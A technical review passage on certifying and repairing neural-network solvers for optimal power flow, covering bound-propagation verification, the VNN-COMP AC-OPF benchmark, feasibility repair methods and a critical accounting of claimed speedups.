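A faster method computes an upper bound on the violation instead of its exact maximum. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the main technique, linear bound propagation. This technique encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines, then combines the lines into one bound that depends only on the input.

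A tiny neural network is enough to show the steps. Its input $x$ is the deviation of a load from its usual value, between −1 and 1, and its output is the overload on a line:

$$v(x)=\max(0,\,x)-2\max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

The true maximum is 0.5, at $x=0.5$. Bound propagation proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the first ReLU with a line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)\le(x+1)/2$.
2. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so it needs a line that is never above it. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\max(0,\,x-0.5)\ge\alpha(x-0.5)$.
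3. Substitute both lines, which gives $v(x)\le(x+1)/2-2\alpha(x-0.5)$.
4. Take the largest value of this expression over the range of $x$. With $\alpha=0$ it is 1.0.

Every allowed value of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust $\alpha$ to lower the bound. With $\alpha=0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound falls to 0.75. That is still 50% above the true maximum, because the line in step 1 lies above the ReLU everywhere except at the ends of the range.

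With many loads, the final bound has the form $a^\top d+c$. If each load can differ from a central value $d_{0,i}$ by up to $\varepsilon$, its maximum is

$$a^\top d_0+\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|+c$$

This is attractive mainly because it takes almost no time to compute, but the errors compound from layer to layer. The lines for each layer depend on the range of its inputs, which is itself a bound computed from the earlier layers. If each of three layers makes the range four times too wide, the final range is 64 times too wide. AC-OPF adds products of voltages and currents, which also need linear bounds. If the ranges of a voltage and a current are both ten times too wide, the range of their product can be a hundred times too wide.

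### Split the problem and search for a threshold

Branch and bound reduces this error by dividing the problem. In the small example, suppose the verifier (the program that computes the bounds) splits the range at $x=0$. For negative $x$, the first ReLU is exactly zero and the overload is at most 0. For positive $x$, it is exactly $x$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the bound is

$$v(x)\le x-(x-0.5)=0.5$$

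The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, which equals the true maximum. In a real neural network, each split can double the number of pieces, so the verifier drops a piece as soon as the bound on that piece proves the property.

A ReLU has a natural splitting point at zero, where its slope changes, but curved functions such as sines and squares have no such point. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points for them in advance and store them in a table. In one of their tests, on a neural network built from sine functions, branching raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60%. Their method is part of the open-source verifier α,β-CROWN. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) also builds on this verifier to check DC-OPF line limits after the loss of a single element.

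Verifiers of this kind answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the violation stays below 0.1 p.u. for every input in the range. Giraud and colleagues turned the answers into a number with a binary search. The search keeps a lower and an upper end, asks about the midpoint and then moves one end:

| Answer for threshold $t$ | What follows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input in the range has a violation above $t$ | Lower the upper end to $t$ |
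| Counterexample found | At least one input has a violation above $t$ | Raise the lower end to that violation |
| Out of time | Nothing | Raise the lower end to $t$ |

The final upper end is the certified bound. It is valid even if some checks time out, because only a proof can lower it. The lower end is less reliable because it rises after a timeout even though nobody has found a violation of that size.

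A counterexample is a specific demand pattern for which the neural network's output violates a constraint, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it. Every violation in an ordinary test set counts as a counterexample. A certified bound rules out any larger violation, but the worst real violation may be far smaller than the bound. The true worst case therefore lies between the largest violation found and the certified bound.

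### Certified bounds on grids of up to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to the setpoint and voltage designs on all four of their grids, allowing the search 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. The certified bounds cover every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

The training penalty in the second version of each neural network also uses bound propagation. A fast form of bound propagation, without branching, computes an upper bound on each constraint's violation, and the penalty is the average of these bounds. This penalty covers the whole load range instead of only the training cases covered by an ordinary penalty. It increased the training time for the voltage design on the 793-bus grid from about 20 hours to 28.

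These are the largest voltage violations for the voltage design, in per unit. The tested values come from 5,000 cases:

| Grid | Standard training, tested | Standard training, certified | Worst-case training, tested | Worst-case training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

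On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training lowered the certified bound on violations from 53 to 0.35, but the largest violation found in testing rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The true worst case was therefore between 0.01 and 53 before this training and between 0.05 and 0.35 after it. The provable range is certainly narrower, but the true worst case may have fallen or risen, so the figures do not establish the reduction in worst-case violations that Giraud and colleagues describe.

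The range is sometimes narrow enough to be informative. On the 118-bus grid, the largest active-power violation found in tests of the voltage design with worst-case training was 1.48 p.u., and the certified bound was 2.32 p.u., so the true worst case is between 148 and 232 MW. With standard training, the range is 121 to 7,098 MW. On the 57-bus grid, worst-case training reduced the certified bound on line overloads to zero, which means that no load in the range studied causes a line overload on that grid.

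For the setpoint design, the certificates cover only what the neural network predicts directly, which is the generators' active outputs and voltages. Bound propagation cannot pass through the iterative power flow calculation that completes the prediction, so the certificates omit line flows, reactive outputs and voltages at load buses, where many of this design's errors appear. On the 300-bus grid, the worst-case-trained version has a certified bound of 0.10 p.u. on generator voltages, but it overloaded a line by 1.77 p.u. in testing.

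Penalising the average bound can also leave individual constraints with large violations. In the voltage design for 118 buses, more than 70% of the generator constraints have certified violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's bound is 10.83%.

### Why a bound of 53 is loose and 0.35 is still too large

A violation of 53 p.u. would put a 345 kV bus at more than 18 million volts. The neural network learned from solutions with voltages near 1 p.u. and exceeded the voltage limits by at most 0.01 p.u. in 5,000 cases. No known input produces a violation close to 53 p.u. Venzke and colleagues computed exact worst cases that were at most 33 times the largest sampled violation, while the bound here is thousands of times the largest sampled violation. This comparison is only suggestive, because they studied DC-OPF and smaller neural networks.

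The likely causes are the time limit and the errors that accumulate during bound propagation. The 793-bus voltage design has three layers of 250 units, and standard training does nothing to keep its bounds tight. Branching could tighten them, but 300 seconds is enough for only a small fraction of the necessary splits. In a search that starts between 0 and 64, the verifier could then time out at 32 and 48, prove 56, time out at 52, and prove 54 and 53. The search would return 53 even though no check found a violation.

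The certified bounds are even larger for generator outputs, because these depend on products of voltages and currents. The bound on active power for the same neural network is 3,820 p.u. (382,000 MW), about 29 times the grid's total nominal load. Giraud and colleagues say these quantities are impractical to verify without worst-case training.

Giraud and colleagues also narrowed the load range step by step for the worst-case-trained versions, until it contained a single pattern with every load at 80% of nominal. For that pattern, one run of the neural network gives the exact violation, so any difference between it and the bound is verification error. For the setpoint design, nearly all the bounds fell close to zero, to at most 5% of their original values. For the voltage design, large bounds persisted even on very small ranges, which they attribute to the nonlinear equations that turn voltages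 into power and flows.

A voltage violation bound of 0.35 p.u. is plausible but too large to operate with. If the permitted band is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., the bound allows voltages from 0.60 to 1.40 p.u., while PJM's load-dump limit is 0.90 p.u. In principle, a designer can use a certified bound as a safety margin by tightening the limits used in training. For example, if a line rated at 200 MW can be overloaded by at most 5 MW, the designer can train with a limit of 195 MW and certify the new neural network against the real rating. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) proposes this for an AC-OPF method whose worst-case violation can be bounded by analysis. Tightening can't compensate for a bound of 0.35 p.u., because moving both voltage limits inwards by that much would leave no permitted band.

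For DC-OPF, designers can aim for a bound of zero on constraint violation from the start. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) determines how large a neural network must be to satisfy every constraint for all inputs in the range, then trains it further on difficult inputs to reduce cost without losing that guarantee. The method requires convex constraints, and those of AC-OPF are not convex.

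### The verification competition's AC-OPF benchmark

Learned AC-OPF solvers are also used to test verifiers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed an AC-OPF benchmark, ml4acopf, which has been part of the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition since at least 2023 (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

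The first part of each neural network in the benchmark predicts an AC-OPF solution from the loads, and the second computes the constraint violations using sines, cosines and squares. This calculation is part of the network because the competition's original file format could not express trigonometric functions. For a 14-bus grid, the network has 22 inputs (the active and reactive demand of 11 loads) and 186 outputs.

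The verifier has to prove that violations stay below a threshold for all loads near a reference pattern that has a feasible solution. There are separate properties for power balance, line flows, generator limits and voltages. For power balance, AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023) gives this example of a threshold at bus $i$, in per unit:

$$|r_i^P|\le\max\left(0.001,\ 0.01\,P_{d,i}\right)$$

The same rule applies to reactive power, using reactive demand. On a 100 MVA base, a bus with a 50 MW load may be off by up to 0.5 MW, and a bus without load by up to 0.1 MW. This is much stricter than a 1% limit on the system total.

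However, the benchmark's designers adjusted the load range and the thresholds until a simple search that follows the slope of the violation uphill no longer found a counterexample easily. They did not choose these settings to match an operator's needs, so a proof shows that a verifier can handle the problem, but not that the neural network is safe to use.

In the 2026 competition, the benchmark had nine neural networks and 69 properties, with an average time limit of ten minutes per property. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the properties and found counterexamples for six, leaving one undecided. Vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI coding assistant, proved or refuted 66, and PyRAT, in fourth place, 40. The six counterexamples show that testing can miss violations,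 because the designers' own search had found none for those properties.

The program that settled 68 of 69 properties here also produced the bound of 53 for Giraud and colleagues, but their task was much larger. A competition property covers loads around one reference pattern, while Giraud and colleagues considered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. A high success rate in the competition therefore does not show that a verifier can produce tight bounds for a grid's whole operating range.

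Rounding complicates even the counterexamples, because verifiers usually use exact arithmetic while a neural network computes with rounded numbers. In 2026, the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed reference program. They accepted a counterexample as proof only if the input was inside the permitted range and the output broke the property without any tolerance. If the output broke the property only with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool received its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had proved the property. That tolerance is a tenth of the smallest power-balance threshold in the AC-OPF benchmark.

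Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Across the main track's 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. On the AC-OPF benchmark, only an early version of the verifier Agate incurred penalties. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with every claim that a property holds, as they already require a counterexample with every claim that it fails.

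## Repair infeasible predictions and measure again

An operator would have to repair an infeasible prediction before using it, because neither testing nor certification removes violations. The generators then follow the repaired dispatch, whose cost, violations and computing time can differ a lot from those of the raw prediction. In the 300-bus DC tests of Liu and colleagues, the network trained with fixed penalties has an average gap of 0.019% and takes 0.48 milliseconds per case. Adding a repair step that removes its violations raises the gap to 0.564% and the time to 11.3 milliseconds.

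### The distance to a feasible dispatch

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all points that satisfy every constraint. The distance from a prediction to this set is

$$\text{dist}(\hat x,\mathcal F)=\min_{x\in\mathcal F}\|x-\hat x\|_2$$

The projection of $\hat x$ is the feasible point closest to it. Klamkin and colleagues warn that the distance between the two can be large even when the violations are tiny.

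Suppose two generators together meet a demand of 200 MW, and a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 51% of the first generator's output and 49% of the second's. A prediction of 150 MW and 50 MW meets demand but puts 101 MW on the line, an overload of 1%. Moving 1 MW from the first generator to the second lowers the flow by only 0.02 MW, so removing the overload requires moving 50 MW. The nearest feasible dispatch is therefore 100 MW from each generator, which is $\sqrt{50^2+50^2}\approx 71$ MW from the prediction in Euclidean distance.

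For a balanced dispatch that violates a single line limit $a^\top p\le b$, the distance is

$$\frac{a^\top\hat p-b}{\|a-\bar a\mathbf 1\|_2}$$

provided the repair doesn't push any generator or other line past its limit. Here $\bar a$ is the average of the entries of $a$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The denominator is small when all generators affect the line almost equally, as in the example, where it is 0.014.

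The feasible set in AC-OPF is not convex, so a solver may find a feasible point that isn't the nearest one. The distance to that point is then only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest feasible point. Sometimes no feasible point exists. For example, a lossless line with a susceptance of 10 p.u. and voltages held at 1.0 p.u. at both ends can deliver at most 1,000 MW. If that line is the only supply to a load of 1,001 MW, a prediction can come within 1 MW of balance, but no repair can make it feasible.

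### Clip, rebalance or project

The simplest repair is clipping, which moves each output that exceeds a limit back to that limit. Take a grid without line limits, a demand of 300 MW and three generators. A costs \$20 per MWh and can produce 200 MW, B costs \$30 and can produce 150 MW, and C costs \$50 and can produce 150 MW. A learned solver predicts 210, 80 and 4 MW:

| Dispatch | A | B | C | Shortfall | Hourly cost | Gap |
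|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 210 MW | 80 MW | 4 MW | 6 MW | \$6,800 | −2.9% |
| Clipped | 200 MW | 80 MW | 4 MW | 16 MW | \$6,600 | −5.7% |
| Clipped, then rebalanced in proportion to spare capacity | 200 MW | 85.2 MW | 14.8 MW | 0 MW | \$7,296 | +4.2% |
| Projected | 200 MW | 88 MW | 12 MW | 0 MW | \$7,240 | +3.4% |
| Optimum | 200 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | \$7,000 | 0% |

Clipping brings A within its limit but increases the shortfall from 6 to 16 MW. The repair in the next row spreads those 16 MW over B and C in proportion to their spare capacity, so two-thirds goes to the most expensive generator. Projection gives B and C 8 MW each. Both repairs produce feasible results, but neither takes prices into account, so the gap changes from −2.9% to at least +3.4%.

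AC methods can make a similar repair for reactive power. In one of the hybrids that Liu and colleagues tested, if all the generators at a bus exceed their reactive limits, the program fixes them at those limits, lets the voltage at the bus vary and runs the power flow calculation again. The slack bus is exempt, and the second calculation can push other quantities out of range. On a 300-bus system, the worst reactive violation after this correction still averages 23 megavars.

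### What projection costs on DC-OPF

For DC-OPF, Liu and colleagues projected the predictions of the network trained with fixed penalties onto the full set of constraints, including line limits. The violations fell to numerical precision on all three grids:

| Grid | Composite violation, before | Average gap, before | Average gap, after | Time per case, before | Time per case, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
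| 30 buses | 0.003 | −0.109% | 0.113% | 0.45 ms | 0.97 ms |
| 118 buses | 0.005 | 0.011% | 0.092% | 0.45 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 300 buses | 0.550 | 0.019% | 0.564% | 0.48 ms | 11.3 ms |

All the gaps after projection are positive, as expected for feasible dispatches. The 0.564% is therefore a real extra cost, whereas the 0.019% also reflected savings from violating constraints.

On 300 buses, projection also raises the prediction error, from 1.17% to 1.33%. The error covers only the non-slack generators, while the raw prediction put the slack generator 48 MW outside its limits on average. Projection has to move that power to other generators, where the change counts towards the error.

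### Train the network together with its repair

Chen and colleagues built the proportional rebalancing from the example into the neural network as its final layers. A sigmoid function first keeps each output between zero and the generator's maximum $\bar p_g$. If the total is below the demand $D$, the next layer computes

$$\tilde p_g=p_g+\eta\,(\bar p_g-p_g),\qquad \eta=\frac{D-\sum_g p_g}{\sum_g\bar p_g-\sum_g p_g}$$

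Every generator uses the same fraction $\eta$ of its spare capacity, so none can exceed its maximum, and the total is exactly $D$. If the predicted total is too high, the layer instead scales all outputs down by the same factor.

Another layer adjusts the outputs to meet the reserve requirement. Suppose two 100 MW units can each hold up to 50 MW in reserve, demand is 110 MW and the reserve requirement is 80 MW. At outputs of 15 and 95 MW, the first unit can hold 50 MW and the second only 5 MW, which is 25 MW short of the requirement. The layer shifts 25 MW of production to the first unit, so they produce 40 and 70 MW and can hold 50 and 30 MW.

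Chen and colleagues prove that, once supply matches demand, this adjustment meets the reserve requirement whenever any feasible dispatch exists. If it fails, the problem is infeasible, so the layer can detect infeasible problems, which an ordinary neural network cannot do. The guarantee holds for any generator limits, which is useful when units switch on and off. It doesn't cover line limits, which are soft constraints in economic dispatch, so an output that counts as feasible can still overload lines.

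The layers also work as a separate repair for a network that was trained without them, but the results are much worse. These are average gaps for networks trained to copy solved cases, with a charge for any remaining violations:

| Grid | Plain network | Plain network, repaired afterwards | Plain network, projected afterwards | Trained with the repair layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 69.6% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 1.4% |
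| 1,354 buses | 48.8% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 9,241 buses | 76.1% | 34.6% | 34.7% | 0.4% |

After the repair, supply equals demand, so the remaining 36% on 300 buses must come from expensive generation or overloaded lines. Projection does no better. A network trained through the layers can learn to predict outputs that become cheap after rebalancing, but a plain network's training doesn't reward such predictions.

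The main advantage of the layers over projection is speed. On a system with 9,241 buses, the rebalancing takes a median of 2.4 microseconds, while projecting onto the same constraints with the commercial solver Gurobi takes 6.9 milliseconds.

### Put the power flow calculation inside the network

AC-OPF has no such simple formula for restoring balance. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) places a power flow calculation inside the neural network. As in the setpoint design, the network predicts only generator settings, and the built-in calculation finds the remaining variables.

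Training is difficult because it depends on how each prediction affects the final cost and violations, and computing this exactly requires solving a large system of equations at every step. Zhang and colleagues instead run eight fast iterations without tracing the effect, then trace it through only the last four. On an 89-bus grid, tracing a single iteration gave a poor training direction, and the network never reached a good solution. Tracing four gave a direction that nearly matched the exact one.

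The balance equations hold to within about $10^{-7}$ on that grid, but training penalises limit violations without ruling them out. The average case violates 2.2 of its 646 limits by more than $10^{-4}$, although the cost gap is only 0.23%. On a 189-bus grid, cases violate only 0.0075 limits on average, and the cost gap is 1.48%. The balance guarantee depends on the power flow iterations converging.

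For DC-OPF, Chehade and Zhu built a network from the iterations of an optimiser, and it enforces the line limits as well if it runs to convergence. They tested it on a 300-bus problem in which one dispatch had to stay within all line limits after any of 32 line outages. Two ordinary learned solvers met this requirement in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. A repair step raised both to 100% but left cost gaps of at least 0.39%. Chehade and Zhu's network satisfied every limit in every case without repair, and its cost gap was practically zero.

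The trained network needs about 2,048 iterations to reach its final accuracy on the ordinary 300-bus problem. At 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds each, these take three to four seconds. Gurobi solves the 300-bus economic dispatch problem of Chen and colleagues in 12 milliseconds on one processor thread. The problems and hardware differ, but the learned method takes hundreds of times longer, so a claim that it is fast would need a direct comparison with a good solver.

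### Hand the case to a solver

Feasibility recovery, the hybrid in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues that solves the OPF problem again after a failed check, uses the conventional solver PIPS. The check covers power flow convergence and the generator, voltage and line limits. Every test case on all three grids failed it, so the neural network never saved a solve:

| Grid | Prediction alone | With recovery | Conventional solver | Composite violation, before | Composite violation, after |
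|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 9.7 ms | 233 ms | 67 ms | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| 118 buses | 11.3 ms | 564 ms | 433 ms | 0.078 | 0.000 |
| 300 buses | 17.9 ms | 1,553 ms | 14,093 ms | 0.686 | 0.074 |

On the two smaller grids, skipping the neural network and using the conventional solver that Liu and colleagues timed for reference would have been quicker. Recovery appears nine times faster than that solver on the 300-bus grid, but it failed on 108 of the 1,000 cases. Feasible dispatches did exist for those 108 cases, because Ipopt had solved all of them when the dataset was made.

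When recovery fails, the program returns the unrepaired result. These failures account for almost all of the remaining average violation of 0.074, because recovery failed in 10.8% of cases and 10.8% of the original average, 0.686, is also 0.074. The 892 successful cases probably have almost no violation, and the other 108 are about as bad as before. An evaluator should report the failure rate and the violations in the failed cases separately, because the average alone could wrongly suggest that recovery leaves small violations in every case.

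The repairs differ in which constraints they enforce:

| Repair | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Limits on the clipped quantities | Power balance and line flows |
| Power flow calculation, inside or after the network | AC power balance, if it converges | Limits on the slack generator, reactive outputs, load-bus voltages and lines |
| Projection for DC-OPF | All DC-OPF constraints, if a feasible dispatch exists | Losses, voltages and reactive power |
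| Repair layers for economic dispatch | Generator limits, total balance and reserves, if a feasible dispatch exists | Line overloads and all AC constraints |
| Optimiser iterations as layers, for DC-OPF | All DC-OPF constraints, at convergence | Violations that remain if it stops early, and all AC constraints |
| Conventional AC-OPF solver | All AC-OPF constraints within its tolerance, if it converges | Cases in which it fails |

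### Start the solver from the prediction

A prediction that is too inaccurate to use might still save a solver some work as its starting point, which is called a warm start. Kemabonta and colleagues tested this with GridSFM, whose raw predictions all needed a solver to become feasible. They ran Ipopt on 50 scenarios from each grid, once from its usual start and once from each of four other starting points. These are the geometric means of the speedups, where a value below 1 means that the warm start was slower:

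| Starting point | South Carolina | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| GridSFM without fine-tuning | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 1,000 cases | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| DC-OPF solution | 1.48 | 1.17 |
| Ipopt's own AC-OPF solution | 1.49 | 1.17 |

With the fine-tuned model, 90% of South Carolina scenarios solved faster, and the median number of iterations fell from 45 to 30.5. In Texas, the speedup was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Starting from the untuned model's predictions made South Carolina solves take almost four times as long as starting without a prediction.

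The comparison with DC-OPF matters most, because a DC-OPF start needs no neural network. That start was almost as good as the fine-tuned model's in South Carolina and slightly better in Texas. A better prediction would not help much either, since Ipopt gained only a factor of 1.49 or 1.17 even when it started from the exact answer. This is probably because an interior-point solver moves its starting point away from the limits and then has to approach them again.

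Whenever both runs converged, they reached the same cost, so warm starting does not make the solution worse. However, it can make the solver less reliable. One Texas run that started from the fine-tuned prediction exceeded the 120-second time limit, although Ipopt had solved the same case from its usual start.

### Count all the time

The published speedups from GridSFM leave out that failed run and the model's prediction time. Including the failed run at its recorded 159.8 seconds lowers the Texas speedup from 1.12 to 1.05. That figure still overstates the benefit, because a geometric mean gives little weight to one very slow case. If the other 49 runs each took the median time of 5.66 seconds, all 50 would take 437 seconds, compared with about 330 seconds from the usual start.

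The untuned model took a median of 1.32 seconds to make a prediction in Texas, and the fine-tuned model should take about as long because it is the same size. Adding this to the median warm-start time gives 6.98 seconds, longer than the 6.63 seconds Ipopt needs without a warm start. In South Carolina, the total is 0.52 seconds against 0.58, which reduces the saving to about a tenth of Ipopt's solve time. Kemabonta and colleagues measured these times on a shared machine without a GPU, so faster hardware could make the comparison more favourable to warm starting.

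Large speedups are even more sensitive to a few cases that need repair. Let $t_p$ be the time for a prediction and its checks, $t_s$ the time for a conventional solve, and $\phi$ the share of cases that still need one. The true speedup is

$$\frac{t_s}{t_p+\phi\,t_s}<\frac1\phi$$

If 1% of cases go to the solver, the speedup cannot reach 100, however fast the neural network is.

On the 189-bus grid, Zhang and colleagues report that their method handles the test set in 0.322 seconds, while the conventional solver MIPS takes 400.6 seconds, a 1,244-fold speedup. At 0.0075 violations per case, the 2,000 test cases contain 15 violated limits. If these are in 15 different cases and MIPS re-solves each in its average time of 0.2 seconds, the total rises to 3.3 seconds and the speedup falls to 120-fold, about a tenth of the published figure. On the 89-bus grid, where the average case violates more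 than two limits, repair could cancel most of the time saved.

The speedup from recovery on 300 buses also falls by about half, from 9.1 to 4.6, if the reference solver takes over the 108 failed cases at its average time. This raises the average time per case from 1,553 to about 3,075 milliseconds.

The baseline solver's speed also needs checking. The reference solver of Liu and colleagues takes 14 seconds for AC-OPF on 300 buses, but Ipopt took a median of 0.56 seconds on the 500-bus South Carolina grid. Their solver takes 3.3 seconds for DC-OPF on 300 buses, so projection appears almost 300 times faster. But Gurobi solves economic dispatch on the same grid in 12 milliseconds, and projection is barely faster than that. Different machines and problem details could explain part of these differences, but are unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 300.

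Batching also changes the speedup. The repair-layer network of Chen and colleagues processes 256 cases of the 9,241-bus grid in 7 milliseconds on a GPU, repair included, while Gurobi takes 914 milliseconds for one case on a single processor thread. The network is therefore about 33,000 times faster for an operator who needs all 256 answers, but only about 130 times faster for one who needs a single answer, if a single case takes as long as the batch.

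Training this network takes about 20 minutes, not counting the search for good settings. Gurobi could solve about 1,300 cases in that time, enough for four and a half days of operation at one dispatch every five minutes. Chen and colleagues expect to retrain the network periodically as the grid changes. A solver that takes under a second is already fast enough for five-minute dispatch. The learned solver is useful for risk studies, which according to Chen and colleagues would require solving hundreds of thousands of dispatch problems within seconds.
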